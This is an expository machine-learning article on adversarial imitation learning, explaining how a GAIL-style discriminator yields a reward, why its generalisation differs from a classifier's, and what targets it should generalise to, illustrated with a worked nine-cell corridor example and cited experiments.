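# What a discriminator in imitation learning should generalise to

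## What is an imitation discriminator, and how does it become a reward?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, called the learner, learns a task from recordings of an expert doing it. The expert may be a human operator or a trained program, and the recordings are called demonstrations. Engineers use imitation when a task is easier to show than to specify. For example, few people could write a formula that scores every possible movement of a robot hand reaching for a cup, but most could guide the hand to the cup.

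Adversarial imitation learning, one family of such methods, trains two neural networks together. One controls the learner. The other, the discriminator, takes in pieces of behaviour and outputs the probability that each came from the expert rather than the learner. A small transformation turns that probability into the learner's reward. A discriminator that classifies recorded behaviour accurately may still give poor rewards when the learner reaches situations far from those in the recordings.

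The formal setting comes from reinforcement learning, where an agent acts in an environment step by step. At step t the environment is in a state s_t and the agent takes an action a_t. The environment then moves to a new state according to its dynamics, a rule that may involve chance. In the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot common in this literature, a state is a list of 11 numbers describing the body and an action is a list of three torques, one per joint. A policy π is the agent's rule for acting: π(a|s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s. A reward function r(s, a) attaches a number to each step, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to raise the expected return,

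r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.97, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 5% as much as an immediate one. In imitation learning, the learner never observes the true reward r. Researchers still use r to judge the learned policy, because the aim is a return close to the expert's.

Behavioural cloning, the simplest approach, uses no rewards. It treats the demonstrations as a labelled dataset, with states as inputs and the expert's actions as labels, and fits a policy by supervised learning. Its weakness is that errors compound. A small mistake takes the learner to a state the expert seldom visited, where the policy has had little training and errs again. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) restates Ross and Bagnell's classic bound, under which the lost reward can grow as εH² if the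 policy errs with probability ε at each of H steps. With one error per thousand decisions over 100 steps, the loss could reach about 10 points out of 100, compared with 0.1 if it grew linearly.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) later proved, in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, that the error of cloning with a logarithmic loss grows only linearly with the horizon when the expert is deterministic and the policy uses the same parameters at every step. For continuous actions, the normal case in robotics, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the error of simple policies can grow exponentially with the horizon unless the expert data is sufficiently spread out.

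### The adversarial loop

One remedy for compounding error is to ask the expert for the right action in every state the learner reaches, which requires an expert on call. Another, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a reward function from the demonstrations and trains a policy on it, often at great computational cost. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, proposed a method, GAIL, that needs only a fixed set of demonstrations and access to the environment. They took the idea from generative adversarial networks, which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, had introduced two years earlier: a generator produces artificial images while a discriminator learns to separate them from real ones, and each improves against the other. In GAIL the policy takes the generator's place and state-action pairs take the place of images.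 Training repeats a short cycle:

1. Run the current policy in the environment and record the state-action pairs it visits.
2. Label the demonstration pairs 1 and the learner's pairs 0, and update the discriminator D to predict the label.
3. Compute a reward from D for each pair the learner visited.
4. Update the policy by reinforcement learning, to raise its expected return under that reward.
5. Go back to the first step with the new policy.

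In this report, D(s, a) means the probability that the state-action pair came from the expert. Ho and Ermon used the opposite convention, with log D as a cost to minimise. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, notes that most modern implementations reverse theirs.

In the second step, the loss for D is −log D(s, a) on each expert pair and −log(1 − D(s, a)) on each learner pair, which is the usual cross-entropy loss for a two-class classifier. The original algorithm alternates between one gradient step on D and one step on the policy, using an optimiser that limits how far the policy can shift at a time. Santana illustrates a round with invented scores. The discriminator first gives the expert's trajectory 0.9 and the learner's 0.3. The policy update then produces a trajectory that scores 0.7, and the discriminator update lowers that trajectory's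 score to 0.5.

An image generator can learn from the gradient of its discriminator D, which indicates how to change each pixel. GAIL cannot pass this gradient to the policy through later states, because those states depend on an environment whose dynamics the algorithm does not know and cannot differentiate. The policy instead receives one number as a reward for each state-action pair it visits, and has to find better behaviour by trial and error. *Model-based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Baram, Anschel and Mannor, 2016) works around the unknown dynamics by learning a model of them and passing gradients through it. *ADP* (2026), a method for humanoid walking, still uses the discriminator only to compute the policy's reward.

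Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, with demonstrations of about 50 state-action pairs each. On the harder locomotion tasks, it almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, whatever the number of demonstrations. On the humanoid, the most complex body, it matched the expert at every dataset size, while cloning never passed 60%. The gap was widest when data were scarce. With four demonstrations of the hopper, cloning earned a total reward of about 51 and GAIL about 3,614, according to figures that Baram and colleagues reproduce. Cloning did better on one task, Reacher, where it needed fewer demonstrations. Although GAIL needed little expert data, it used about as much interaction with the environment as training the experts from the true reward had taken.

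### What the optimal discriminator computes

To say what D estimates, one needs a description of behaviour that covers states as well as actions. The occupancy measure of a policy provides it:

ρ_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s, a_t = a | π)

The policy's occupancy measure is the share of its time that it spends at each state-action pair, with early steps weighted more heavily. The factor (1 − γ) makes the shares add up to 1. Ho and Ermon leave this factor out, which changes only the scale. The expert's occupancy measure is ρ_E.

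A policy's occupancy measure determines its expected return, which is the average of r(s, a) under ρ_π, divided by (1 − γ). If the learner's occupancy measure equals the expert's, the two have the same expected return under any reward function of states and actions, even one that nobody has written down. The occupancy measure also determines the policy in the states the policy visits, because dividing ρ_π(s, a) by the total occupancy of state s gives π(a|s). A learner that matches the expert's occupancy measure therefore acts as the expert does in those states.

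Now suppose that D could take any value at each point independently, with unlimited data and equal numbers of expert and learner samples. Training would then maximise

Σ_(s,a) [ρ_E(s, a) log D(s, a) + ρ_π(s, a) log(1 − D(s, a))]

Each point contributes its own term, so the maximisation can proceed one point at a time. Write a for the expert's occupancy there, b for the learner's and y for the value of D. The term is a log y + b log(1 − y), and its derivative, a/y − b/(1 − y), is zero when a(1 − y) = by, that is, when y = a/(a + b). The second derivative is negative, which makes this a maximum. Hence

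D*(s, a) = ρ_E(s, a) / (ρ_E(s, a) + ρ_π(s, a))

Goodfellow and colleagues proved this result for images, and it holds unchanged here. Wherever the two occupancies match, D* is ρ_E/(2ρ_E) = 1/2, which means the pair gives no information about which agent produced it. If they match everywhere, the learner has reproduced the expert's behaviour. At a pair that neither agent visits, both terms are zero and every value of D scores equally well, so the formula does not determine D there.

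For the optimal discriminator, D*/(1 − D*) = ρ_E/ρ_π, so its logit, log D* − log(1 − D*), is the logarithm of the density ratio, the expert's occupancy of the pair divided by the learner's. This assumes equal numbers of expert and learner samples. With k expert samples for every learner sample, the ratio is k times too large and the logit shifts by log k at every point.

Baram and colleagues split the ratio further, into two factors:

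ρ_E(s, a)/ρ_π(s, a) = [π_E(a|s)/π(a|s)] × [ρ_E(s)/ρ_π(s)]

The first factor compares how likely each agent is to take this action in this state, and the second compares how often each agent is in the state. A learner that does exactly what the expert would do can therefore still receive a low score if the expert rarely visits that state. Cloning has no counterpart to the second factor, which lets the discriminator steer a learner back towards states the expert visits often.

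This describes an ideal case. Real demonstrations are few, and in a large environment they omit almost every pair. Ho and Ermon pointed out that a learner that matched such a sample exactly could never produce a pair missing from it. GAIL uses a neural network for D instead of a table of counts, and the network assigns values to unrecorded pairs by extending whatever pattern it found in the recorded ones.

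### From ratio to reward

Researchers have converted the discriminator's probability into a reward in several ways. The table below shows the three most common forms, where h is the logit. The last column is for a pair with ρ_E = 0.03 and ρ_π = 0.01, which the expert visits three times as often as the learner, so D* = 0.03/0.04 = 0.75. The other two columns are for a pair that both visit equally often and a pair that the learner visits three times as often as the expert.

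| Reward | In terms of the logit | D = 0.25 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | log(1 + e^h) | 0.29 | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| log D | −log(1 + e^(−h)) | −1.39 | −0.69 | −0.29 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | h | −1.10 | 0 | 1.10 |

The first is GAIL's own reward, rewritten so that D is the probability that a pair came from the expert. The third is the reward of AIRL, a later method that aims to recover a reusable reward function. All three rank the pairs in the same order and draw the learner towards pairs it visits less often than the expert does. They differ in how steeply they rise and in their sign. The sign alone can encourage longer or shorter episodes. Under all three, a pair's reward depends on how often the learner visits it. If the learner comes to visit the 0.03 pair as often as the expert does, D* falls from 0.75 to 0.5 and the third reward falls from 1.10 to zero, although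 the pair is as good or bad for the task as before.

Two of these forms have a theoretical justification. Averaged over the learner's visits, the logit reward is Σ ρ_π log(ρ_E/ρ_π), which is minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from ρ_π to ρ_E, a standard measure of mismatch that is zero only when the distributions agree. Raising the average reward therefore reduces the mismatch. GAIL's form corresponds to the Jensen–Shannon divergence, as *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019) explains. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is symmetric and bounded, while the Kullback–Leibler divergence is neither. In the direction used here, the Kullback–Leibler divergence increases far more when the learner does what the expert never does than when it leaves out some of what the expert does. Both correspondences assume an optimal discriminator.

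Which reward works better depends on the data. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents with varying settings. The logit reward did best when the demonstrations came from another trained program, and −log(1 − D) did best when they came from people. Only two of the ten tasks had human demonstrations, so the second finding is weaker. Work from 2026 still uses different forms. *TAD* (2026) uses a logit reward to train robot policies that act on camera images and written instructions. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) uses log D to train a language model. Its discriminator takes eight summary features of a response as input, including the response's length and a helpfulness score.

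Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, separate the method into two parts that earlier work had often treated as one: density ratio estimation, in which the discriminator estimates ρ_E/ρ_π, and reward assignment, in which a formula turns that estimate into a reward. To isolate the formula's effect, they kept the rest of the algorithm fixed and had a language model propose and recombine 200 candidate formulas, scoring each by how closely the resulting policy matched the expert in a small arcade game. The best-scoring formula was 0.5 · sigmoid(h) · (tanh(h) + 1), where sigmoid(h) is D. It stays between 0 and 1, and gives the 0.03 pair a reward of 0.675. In that game, it cut the distance to the expert's trajectories by 20% compared with GAIL's formula, and it also had the higher average score on games and robot tasks outside the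 search.

A better reward formula can make training steadier and bring the final policy closer to the expert, but it cannot add information that the ratio estimate lacks, because that estimate is its only input. Two states with the same logit get the same reward, whether the network learned that logit from thousands of recorded pairs or extrapolated it to a state that appears in no data.

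## How does a discriminator's generalisation differ from a classifier's?

In supervised learning, generalisation has a settled meaning. Take a network that sorts X-ray images by whether they show a fracture. Its designers assume one fixed distribution P that produces every image x together with its label y, both in training and in later use. They want a low risk, which is the average loss over that distribution:

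R(f) = E_(x,y)∼P [loss(f(x), y)]

The designers can't compute R directly, so they set some labelled images aside, train on the rest and measure the error on the held-out ones. If the held-out images come from P and played no part in training, their average loss is an unbiased estimate of R. A large gap between training error and held-out error means that the network has fitted patterns peculiar to its training sample. The correct label depends on whether the patient's bone is broken, not on which network classifies the image.

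A discriminator can use the same architecture and cross-entropy loss as this classifier, but the assumptions that make held-out error meaningful mostly fail for it.

### The label records who acted

The label on a state-action pair records whether the expert or the learner produced it, which may not be possible to tell from the pair alone. If both agents bring the hopper to the same posture and apply the same torques, the pair enters the training data once labelled 1 and once labelled 0, and both labels are correct. For the pair from the earlier reward table, where ρ_E = 0.03 and ρ_π = 0.01, three of every four copies are labelled 1. The network should therefore output 0.75 there, and an output of 1 is wrong even though it agrees with most of the labels.

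Ordinary classifiers sometimes face a milder version of this. Two patients with identical records can have different outcomes, so the best prediction is a probability, but often all that matters is which side of 0.5 it falls on. A discriminator's exact output matters because it becomes a reward. Outputs of 0.51 and 0.99 both count as "expert" in an accuracy score, but their logits are 0.04 and 4.60, so under the logit reward the second output gives the learner more than a hundred times as much reward as the first.

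### The right answer moves with the learner

A patient's chance of recovery does not depend on how far the training of a classifier has got. The correct output of a discriminator does depend on how far the learner has got. Hold the expert's occupancy of a pair at 0.03 and let the learner visit it more and more often:

| Learner's occupancy ρ_π | Optimal output D* | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 0.91 | 2.30 |
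| 0.03 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.06 | 0.33 | −0.69 |

The pair, the expert and the environment are the same in every row. A network that had learned the value 0.91 perfectly would be badly wrong once the learner matched the expert, and more data from the earlier round would not help. Held-out pairs also become outdated, because they measure the error against an earlier version of the learner.

Baram and colleagues wrote in 2016 that this violates the basic assumption of supervised learning, that examples are drawn independently from one distribution. Their learning rate fell over time, so the earliest examples, which came from the least trained policies, had the most influence on the final network. They tried pretraining all the networks on expert data and restarting the learning rate several times, without significant success.

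The problem has come back with language models. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) calls it the moving-target problem. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues train a small model to imitate a larger one that supplies only text, using a discriminator that scores whole responses to the same prompt. They prove that the optimal score is again a log density ratio, up to a constant that depends only on the prompt. In their example, the expert gives response A 80% of the time and response B 20%, while the learner does the reverse. The optimal score is then higher for A than for B by log 16, about 2.77.

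They also tested how well a real discriminator keeps up with the learner, by measuring its accuracy on fresh responses from the current learner just before each of 748 updates. Its accuracy fell below chance six times, with a low of 41.4%. Some of that may be sampling noise, and the figures come from a single run, but a score below chance suggests that what the network had learned from earlier responses was misleading for the new ones.

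When they filled half of each discriminator batch with responses from earlier versions of the learner, the number of dips fell to one. The mixture also changes what the discriminator estimates. If past learners gave A half the time, the mixture contains 35% A, and the gap in the example drops from 2.77 to 2.01. Orsini and colleagues also got their best results in simulated control when they drew the learner's samples from the largest possible store of past behaviour. The learner does better with a discriminator that estimates a deliberately outdated ratio, which is odd by the standards used to judge a classifier.

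### An optimiser chooses the test points

A discriminator's mistakes change the learner's behaviour, because reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent, whereas a classifier's mistakes don't change which X-rays arrive at a hospital. When the discriminator scores a behaviour too low, the learner avoids it and misses an opportunity, but when the score is too high, the learner keeps repeating the behaviour.

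A held-out test measures a discriminator's typical error, but a learner that maximises the discriminator's score tends to find behaviours whose scores are too high. Suppose the learner can choose among 1,000 equally good behaviours, and the discriminator's logit for each has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The expected error is zero for a behaviour picked at random, but about +3.2 for the one with the highest score. This figure is only illustrative, because errors at neighbouring points are correlated in a real network, but a wider search will still tend to find larger errors.

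An experiment by Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* fits this account. They trained a discriminator on the responses of a fixed learner, then froze the discriminator and used it as the reward. After about 300 training steps, the learner was writing responses of up to 1,300 tokens (word fragments), while those of the expert, GPT-5-Chat, averaged about 329 on the main test set. When the discriminator was instead trained alongside the learner, training stayed stable for thousands of steps, probably because each update labels the learner's latest responses as non-expert, which lowers any score that was too high.

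Huang, Tan and colleagues (2026) saw a similar collapse in *GLARE* when they used a frozen discriminator to train a language model to continue transcripts of real meetings. *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher* (2026) warns that a learned reward may extrapolate poorly once the policy drifts far from the demonstrations. Its method therefore adds a second training signal that corrects the policy's actions directly rather than through the reward.

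Co-training makes the discriminator's task easier because it only has to be roughly accurate on behaviour the learner can reach before the next update. A frozen discriminator has to be accurate on any behaviour the learner may reach during the entire search.

### What an accuracy figure can mean

For the X-ray classifier, higher held-out accuracy is better. For a discriminator, the highest achievable accuracy itself depends on the learner. With equal numbers of expert and learner samples, no discriminator can on average exceed

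1/2 + 1/4 Σ_(s,a) |ρ_E(s, a) − ρ_π(s, a)|

on fresh data. Consider a learner that reproduces the expert's behaviour 90% of the time and spends the other 10% on things the expert never does. The sum is 0.2, so the ceiling is 55%, and a discriminator that reaches 55% is perfect. Against a hopper that falls over at once, almost any network would score close to 100%.

A discriminator's accuracy near 100% on the training data may mean that the learner is still poor, or that the discriminator has memorised the demonstrations. An accuracy near 50% may mean that the learner has succeeded, or that the discriminator is too weak to detect real differences.

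The extreme case of memorisation is easy to build:

D_mem(s, a) = 1 if (s, a) is one of the recorded expert pairs, and 0 otherwise

In continuous control, states and actions are lists of real numbers, so the learner will practically never land exactly on a recorded pair. D_mem therefore classifies all of its training data correctly. It is even the optimal discriminator for that finite sample, because putting the recorded frequencies into ρ_E/(ρ_E + ρ_π) gives 1 for every demonstration pair and 0 for every learner pair. But if the same expert performs the task again, the new pairs will differ from the old ones in some decimal place, and D_mem will output 0 on all of them. D_mem is also useless as a reward, because under GAIL's −log(1 − D) the learner gets zero at every pair it visits, however close its behaviour is to the expert's.

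On fresh data, D_mem classifies every learner pair correctly and every expert pair incorrectly, so its overall accuracy is 50%. An ideal discriminator also scores 50% when the learner is perfect. Separate error rates for expert and learner samples can distinguish the two cases, because D_mem makes all its errors on expert samples.

Tucker, Gleave and Russell (2018) ran a test of this kind in *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games*, using Catcher, a game with a paddle and falling blocks, and the racing game Enduro. Their demonstrations were eight trajectories from a trained program. They showed the discriminator new trajectories from the same program, counted how often it classified them as the learner's, and took any rate above 50% as a sign of overfitting. Training on larger sets of samples greatly reduced the rate in both games. On Enduro, compressing the images into a short code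 reduced the rate even more than larger sets did, but the size of the dataset had more effect on the learner's score.

The 50% line is only a rule of thumb. If one pair accounts for 60% of the expert's behaviour and the learner only repeats that pair, the optimal discriminator outputs 0.6/1.6, or 0.375, for it and so rejects 60% of the expert's samples. Comparing the rejection rate on fresh expert pairs with the rate on the recorded ones is safer.

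### Separating the expert from the learner, and ranking what the learner does

A discriminator could reliably recognise new expert data and still guide the learner poorly, because the learner has to choose among the behaviours it can currently produce, and the expert's behaviour may not yet be one of them.

*Auto-Encoding Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2022) illustrates this with an expert that always moves at velocity 2 and an otherwise identical learner that moves at 1.9. A discriminator can separate the two perfectly with a cut-off at 1.95, and the learner then gets a low reward even though it has almost solved the task. A learner that stood still would also fall below the cut-off, and if the discriminator's output is flat there, it would get the same reward as the learner moving at 1.9.

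Huang and colleagues make the same point with a quantity they call the reward margin. In their task, x is the transcript of a meeting up to some moment, together with a question that the meeting has yet to settle. The participants' real continuation is y⁺, the learner's attempts are y_1, y_2 and so on, and r is the discriminator's score:

Δ(x) = r(x, y⁺) − max_k r(x, y_k)

A positive margin means the real continuation scored higher than every attempt. As the paper points out, even a large margin does not establish that the score distinguishes useful variations among the attempts. The invented scores below show why.

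| Discriminator | Real continuation | Good attempt | Fair attempt | Poor attempt | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 10 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 8 |

B is the only useful reward of the three, even though it separates the real continuation least clearly. A has the largest margin but gives the learner no signal it can use to improve. C also has a large margin, but it would train the learner to get worse.

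The ranking matters even more because of how language models learn from such scores. In the method of Ye and colleagues, the learner writes eight responses to each prompt. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The expert's response is not in the group, so its score has no direct effect on the policy update. The division also removes the scale, so three responses that score −5.00, −5.01 and −5.02 change the policy as much as three that score 2, 1 and 0. If the small differences are noise, they affect the policy as much as real differences would.

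A small or negative margin is no easier to interpret. Huang and colleagues report that the margin became strongly negative with a frozen discriminator, meaning that the learner's text scored higher than what people had really said, and stayed closer to zero with co-training. They consider this consistent with the learner exploiting the frozen reward, but note that a change in the quality of the attempts or the scale of the scores could also move the margin.

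A more powerful discriminator also does not reliably give a better ranking. When Ye and colleagues increased the discriminator's size from 3 to 7 billion parameters for a 3-billion-parameter learner, the learner's score on their main test fell from 48.9 to 47.8. Baram and colleagues, working with far smaller networks on simulated robots, had recommended a discriminator about twice the size of the policy. There seems to be no general rule about size.

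In *RILe*, Albaba, Christen and colleagues (2024) correlated changes in GAIL's reward with changes in the learner's performance as a simulated humanoid robot learned to walk. The correlation was positive at first, then turned negative and stayed negative. They suspect that the discriminator saturates, so its outputs change too little to reflect small improvements. The drop may also occur partly because even an ideal discriminator lowers its scores on expert pairs as the learner catches up with the expert.

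### Why image generators tolerate memorisation

Researchers who train image generators have long known that their discriminators memorise training data, and many accept this. *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (2018) introduced BigGAN, which produced the most realistic images of its time. Its discriminators correctly classified more than 98% of the training photographs but only 50–55% of unseen photographs from the same collection, whatever regularisation the researchers used. They accepted this because, in their view, the discriminator's role is to give the generator a useful learning signal and "not explicitly to generalize". However, the theorists Zhang, Zhou and colleagues argue in *On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* (2017) that the set of possible discriminators should be large enough to identify the true distribution and small enough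 to go beyond memorising samples.

The tolerance makes sense because engineers usually keep the generator and discard the discriminator. *Stop Throwing Away Discriminators!* (2021) instead reuses the discriminator after training to correct another network's mistakes in outlining objects in images. Memorisation then becomes a practical problem. The paper shows a discriminator that still recognised generated examples but labelled unseen real ones as fake, the same error D_mem makes.

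Someone who wants only a trained policy can discard an imitation discriminator in the same way, and its faults matter only if they misled the learner during training. To be reused as a reward for other policies, the discriminator must give sensible scores to behaviour that the original learner never produced, with no further updates to correct scores that are too high.

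## What should a discriminator generalise to?

The correct output for a discriminator depends on what it is used for. An engineer may want it to classify new data from the same two agents, guide a learner through the rest of its training, train a second policy once the first is finished, or supply the reward in a changed environment. Researchers use "generalisation" to mean success at any of these tasks.

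| Target | Where the discriminator must work | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh samples | New data from the same expert and the same learner | The true density ratio, so D = ρ_E/(ρ_E + ρ_π) |
| Guidance | States that later versions of the learner reach, while D keeps being updated | Higher scores for moves back towards expert behaviour |
| Retraining | Anything a new policy tries in the same environment, with D frozen | Any reward under which only behaviour as good as the expert's earns the most |
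| Transfer | New start states, goals or dynamics, with D frozen | A reward that favours the same behaviour as the task's true reward |

The word "only" in the retraining row matters because a constant reward makes every policy optimal, including the expert's, but gives a new policy nothing to learn from. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, and this set always includes constant rewards. Ho and Ermon use a stricter definition, in which inverse reinforcement learning looks for a cost that makes the expert uniquely optimal.

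### A corridor of nine cells

In a simple example, an agent in a corridor of cells numbered 0 to 8 has to reach cell 6. At each step it moves one cell left or right or stays where it is, and an episode is a sequence of five cells. The true reward is 1 for each step spent at cell 6 and 0 elsewhere. The expert walks 2, 3, 4, 5, 6. The first, untrained learner walks 2, 1, 0, 0, 0. To keep the arithmetic short, the discriminator D takes only the cell as input, every visit counts equally, and the learner's reward is D's output.

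| Cell | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's occupancy | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Learner's occupancy | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Optimal D | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | undefined | undefined |

This D fully meets the fresh-sample target. If both agents repeat their walks, it classifies 90% of the new visits correctly, counting its guesses at cell 2 as right half the time, and no discriminator could do better. The undefined values at cells 7 and 8 don't affect this accuracy, because no sample falls there.

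If we freeze D and train a new policy on it, walking to the goal earns 0.5 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4.5. The path 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, which stops one cell from the start and waits there, also earns 4.5, although its true reward is zero. The frozen D therefore fails the retraining target. Adding the action to D's input would not fix this, because neither agent has ever waited at cell 3, so D's value for that cell and action would be undefined, as it is at cell 8.

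Co-training corrects the mistake after the learner has made it. A learner that waits at cell 3 spends 0.8 of its time there, compared with the expert's 0.2, so the optimal D at that cell drops from 1 to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8) = 0.2. Waiting now earns 1.3 and walking to the goal earns 3.7. The table below continues the process with a lazy learner. In each round, this learner takes the path that earns the most under the latest D, choosing the one that stops soonest if several tie. D stays at 0 in cells 0 and 1 throughout.

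| Learner's path | Updated D at cells 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | Learner's path earns | Expert's path earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.5, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 2, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 0.5, 0.2, 1, 1, 1 | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| 2, 3, 4, 4, 4 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.25, 1, 1 | 1.75 | 3.25 |
| 2, 3, 4, 5, 5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.33, 1 | 2.17 | 2.83 |
| 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The learner reaches the goal although none of the five discriminators matches the task's reward. The guidance target requires only that each discriminator reward the learner's latest bad behaviour less than the next step towards the goal.

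The discriminator in the fourth row, if frozen, would train a new policy correctly from cell 2, because the expert's path earns more than any other. The discriminator in the last row is the optimal one for a perfect learner but, surprisingly, it would fail, because standing still at cell 2 earns 2.5, as much as the expert's path.

For the transfer target, start an agent at cell 8. Under the true reward it should walk to cell 6 and stay there. No demonstration and no version of the learner has ever visited cells 7 and 8, so any value of D fits there equally well. Here is what three possible choices do when added to the first discriminator:

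| D at cell 7 | D at cell 8 | Staying at 8 earns | Walking 8, 7, 6, 6, 6 earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

The agent leaves for the goal area, has no preference, or stays where it is, depending on numbers that the training data did not determine. A real network would extend the pattern it found in the visited cells. Suppose its logit is a straight line, 5 × (cell − 2). This fits the data almost perfectly, with D at 0.007 in cell 1, 0.5 in cell 2 and 0.993 in cell 3. The logit reward is then 30 per step in cell 8 and 20 at the goal, so the agent stays at the end of the corridor.

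A discriminator that takes only the cell as input also can't generalise to a new goal, because it gives the same rewards wherever the goal is. It would need the goal as a second input, and demonstrations with a single goal can't show how the output should depend on the goal.

### Where the targets conflict

A discriminator can be too accurate to guide the learner, as in the earlier example of a learner moving at 1.9 and an expert at 2. In the corridor's first round, D is 0 at both cell 0 and cell 1, so the learner gets no reward for stepping from 0 to 1. A smoother function, with 0.1 at cell 0 and 0.3 at cell 1, would guide the learner better even though it estimates the density ratio less accurately. Diwan, Urain and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-Conditioned Energy-Based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)*, point out that a perfect discriminator gives the learner zero or constant rewards. *Feature-Based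 vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations* (2025) says this is mainly a danger early in training, when the learner's movements are still far from the expert's and easy to tell apart.

An experiment in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* is consistent with this. The learner is normally trained on the expert's responses before adversarial training begins. Skipping that step lowered the final score on the main test from 50.8 to 49.7. The paper attributes the drop to a discriminator that could tell the learner from the expert too easily at the start, but a learner that skips this step also starts out weaker, which could itself lower the score.

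One response is to train the reward on the space between the learner's movements and the expert's. *Flow-Matched Motion Priors* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) pairs the learner's recent movements with recorded expert movements and fits a reward along paths that connect them. In controlled tests, this reward generalised much better beyond the batch of movements it was fitted on than rewards fitted only at the ends of the paths. This result is about guidance, and it leaves open whether the reward would train a new policy or work in a new environment.

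A discriminator can also rank behaviour correctly but give too weak a signal. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026) is a benchmark based on a table game in which each player steers a peg to hit a ball. Its GAIL discriminator gave steadily lower logits as the peg got farther from the ball, a perfect rank correlation with a feature that matters in the game. The policy still played poorly, possibly because the logits' narrow range gave the learner too little reward for moving closer.

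Guidance and retraining conflict because a discriminator trained alongside the learner can forget what it learned about states the learner has stopped visiting. In the corridor's second round, the learner no longer visits cells 0 and 1. If D trains only on the latest samples, nothing keeps its value at 0 in those cells, and a real network could drift to any value. This may not affect the current learner, but a new policy starts untrained and is likely to visit those cells. Fu, Luo and Levine (2018), who introduced AIRL in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report that learned rewards commonly explain behaviour only near the current policy and are hard to optimise from scratch. To reduce the problem, they also train the discriminator on learner samples from the previous 20 iterations.

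Ma and colleagues give the example of a language model that answers a question with an invented fact, then switches to an unhelpful refusal after an update. A discriminator that trains only on the latest responses now gets little evidence against the invented fact, which the model could easily produce again. If half of each batch comes from earlier versions of the model, the total loss can't fall below half of the loss on those earlier comparisons, so the discriminator has to do well on them to reach a low total loss.

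Under the fresh-sample target, keeping old samples makes the discriminator a worse estimate of the current density ratio, but it also makes the discriminator more suitable for reuse. Suppose half the learner's samples in the corridor's second round come from the first round. The optimal D stays fixed at 0 in cells 0 and 1, as a new policy needs, but its value at cell 3 becomes 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4) = 0.33 instead of 0.2.

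A reward that passes the retraining test can still fail when the start state changes. Suppose the reward is 1 for every step to the right. The expert's path is the only one from cell 2 that earns the maximum of 4, so a new policy trained on this reward would copy the expert exactly. But the same reward makes an agent that starts in cell 8 push against the end wall.

Designing for transfer can make imitation worse. Fu and colleagues argue that a reward must depend only on the state to transfer across arbitrary changes in dynamics. On the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, their method scored 1,840 when the reward could also depend on the action, slightly above the expert's 1,811, but only 892 with a state-only reward. The drop was much smaller on a four-legged robot, from 1,239 to 1,089, and there was almost no drop on a simulated swimmer, so the effect of the restriction varies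 with the task.

### Must a discriminator be a reusable reward?

Ho and Ermon designed GAIL on the view that the discriminator need not recover the expert's cost function. Imitation usually aims to act as the expert does, and researchers often judge inverse reinforcement learning by the policies it produces. Ho and Ermon therefore asked why an algorithm should learn a cost function at all, when doing so takes a lot of computation and still doesn't tell the learner how to act. They describe the discriminator as a "local cost function" that moves the policy towards expert-like regions. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) likewise describes GAIL as a method that constrains behaviour without explicitly trying to recover the reward.

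Their mathematics supports this reading, with one qualification. They show that inverse reinforcement learning and occupancy matching are dual forms of one optimisation problem. Occupancy matching searches for a policy whose occupancy measure equals the expert's, while inverse reinforcement learning searches for a cost for each state-action pair, so that together the costs penalise any departure from the expert's occupancy. If an algorithm finds these costs exactly, and the policy also gets a bonus for acting randomly, then a new policy trained on the costs reproduces the expert's occupancy measure. In principle, then, a reward from this family can meet the retraining target.

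The result depends on the bonus because it makes the best policy unique. But in their experiments, Ho and Ermon set it to zero on every task except Reacher. Without the bonus, a constant reward is a valid end point, as in the last row of the corridor table. Following the expert's path and standing still are then both optimal.

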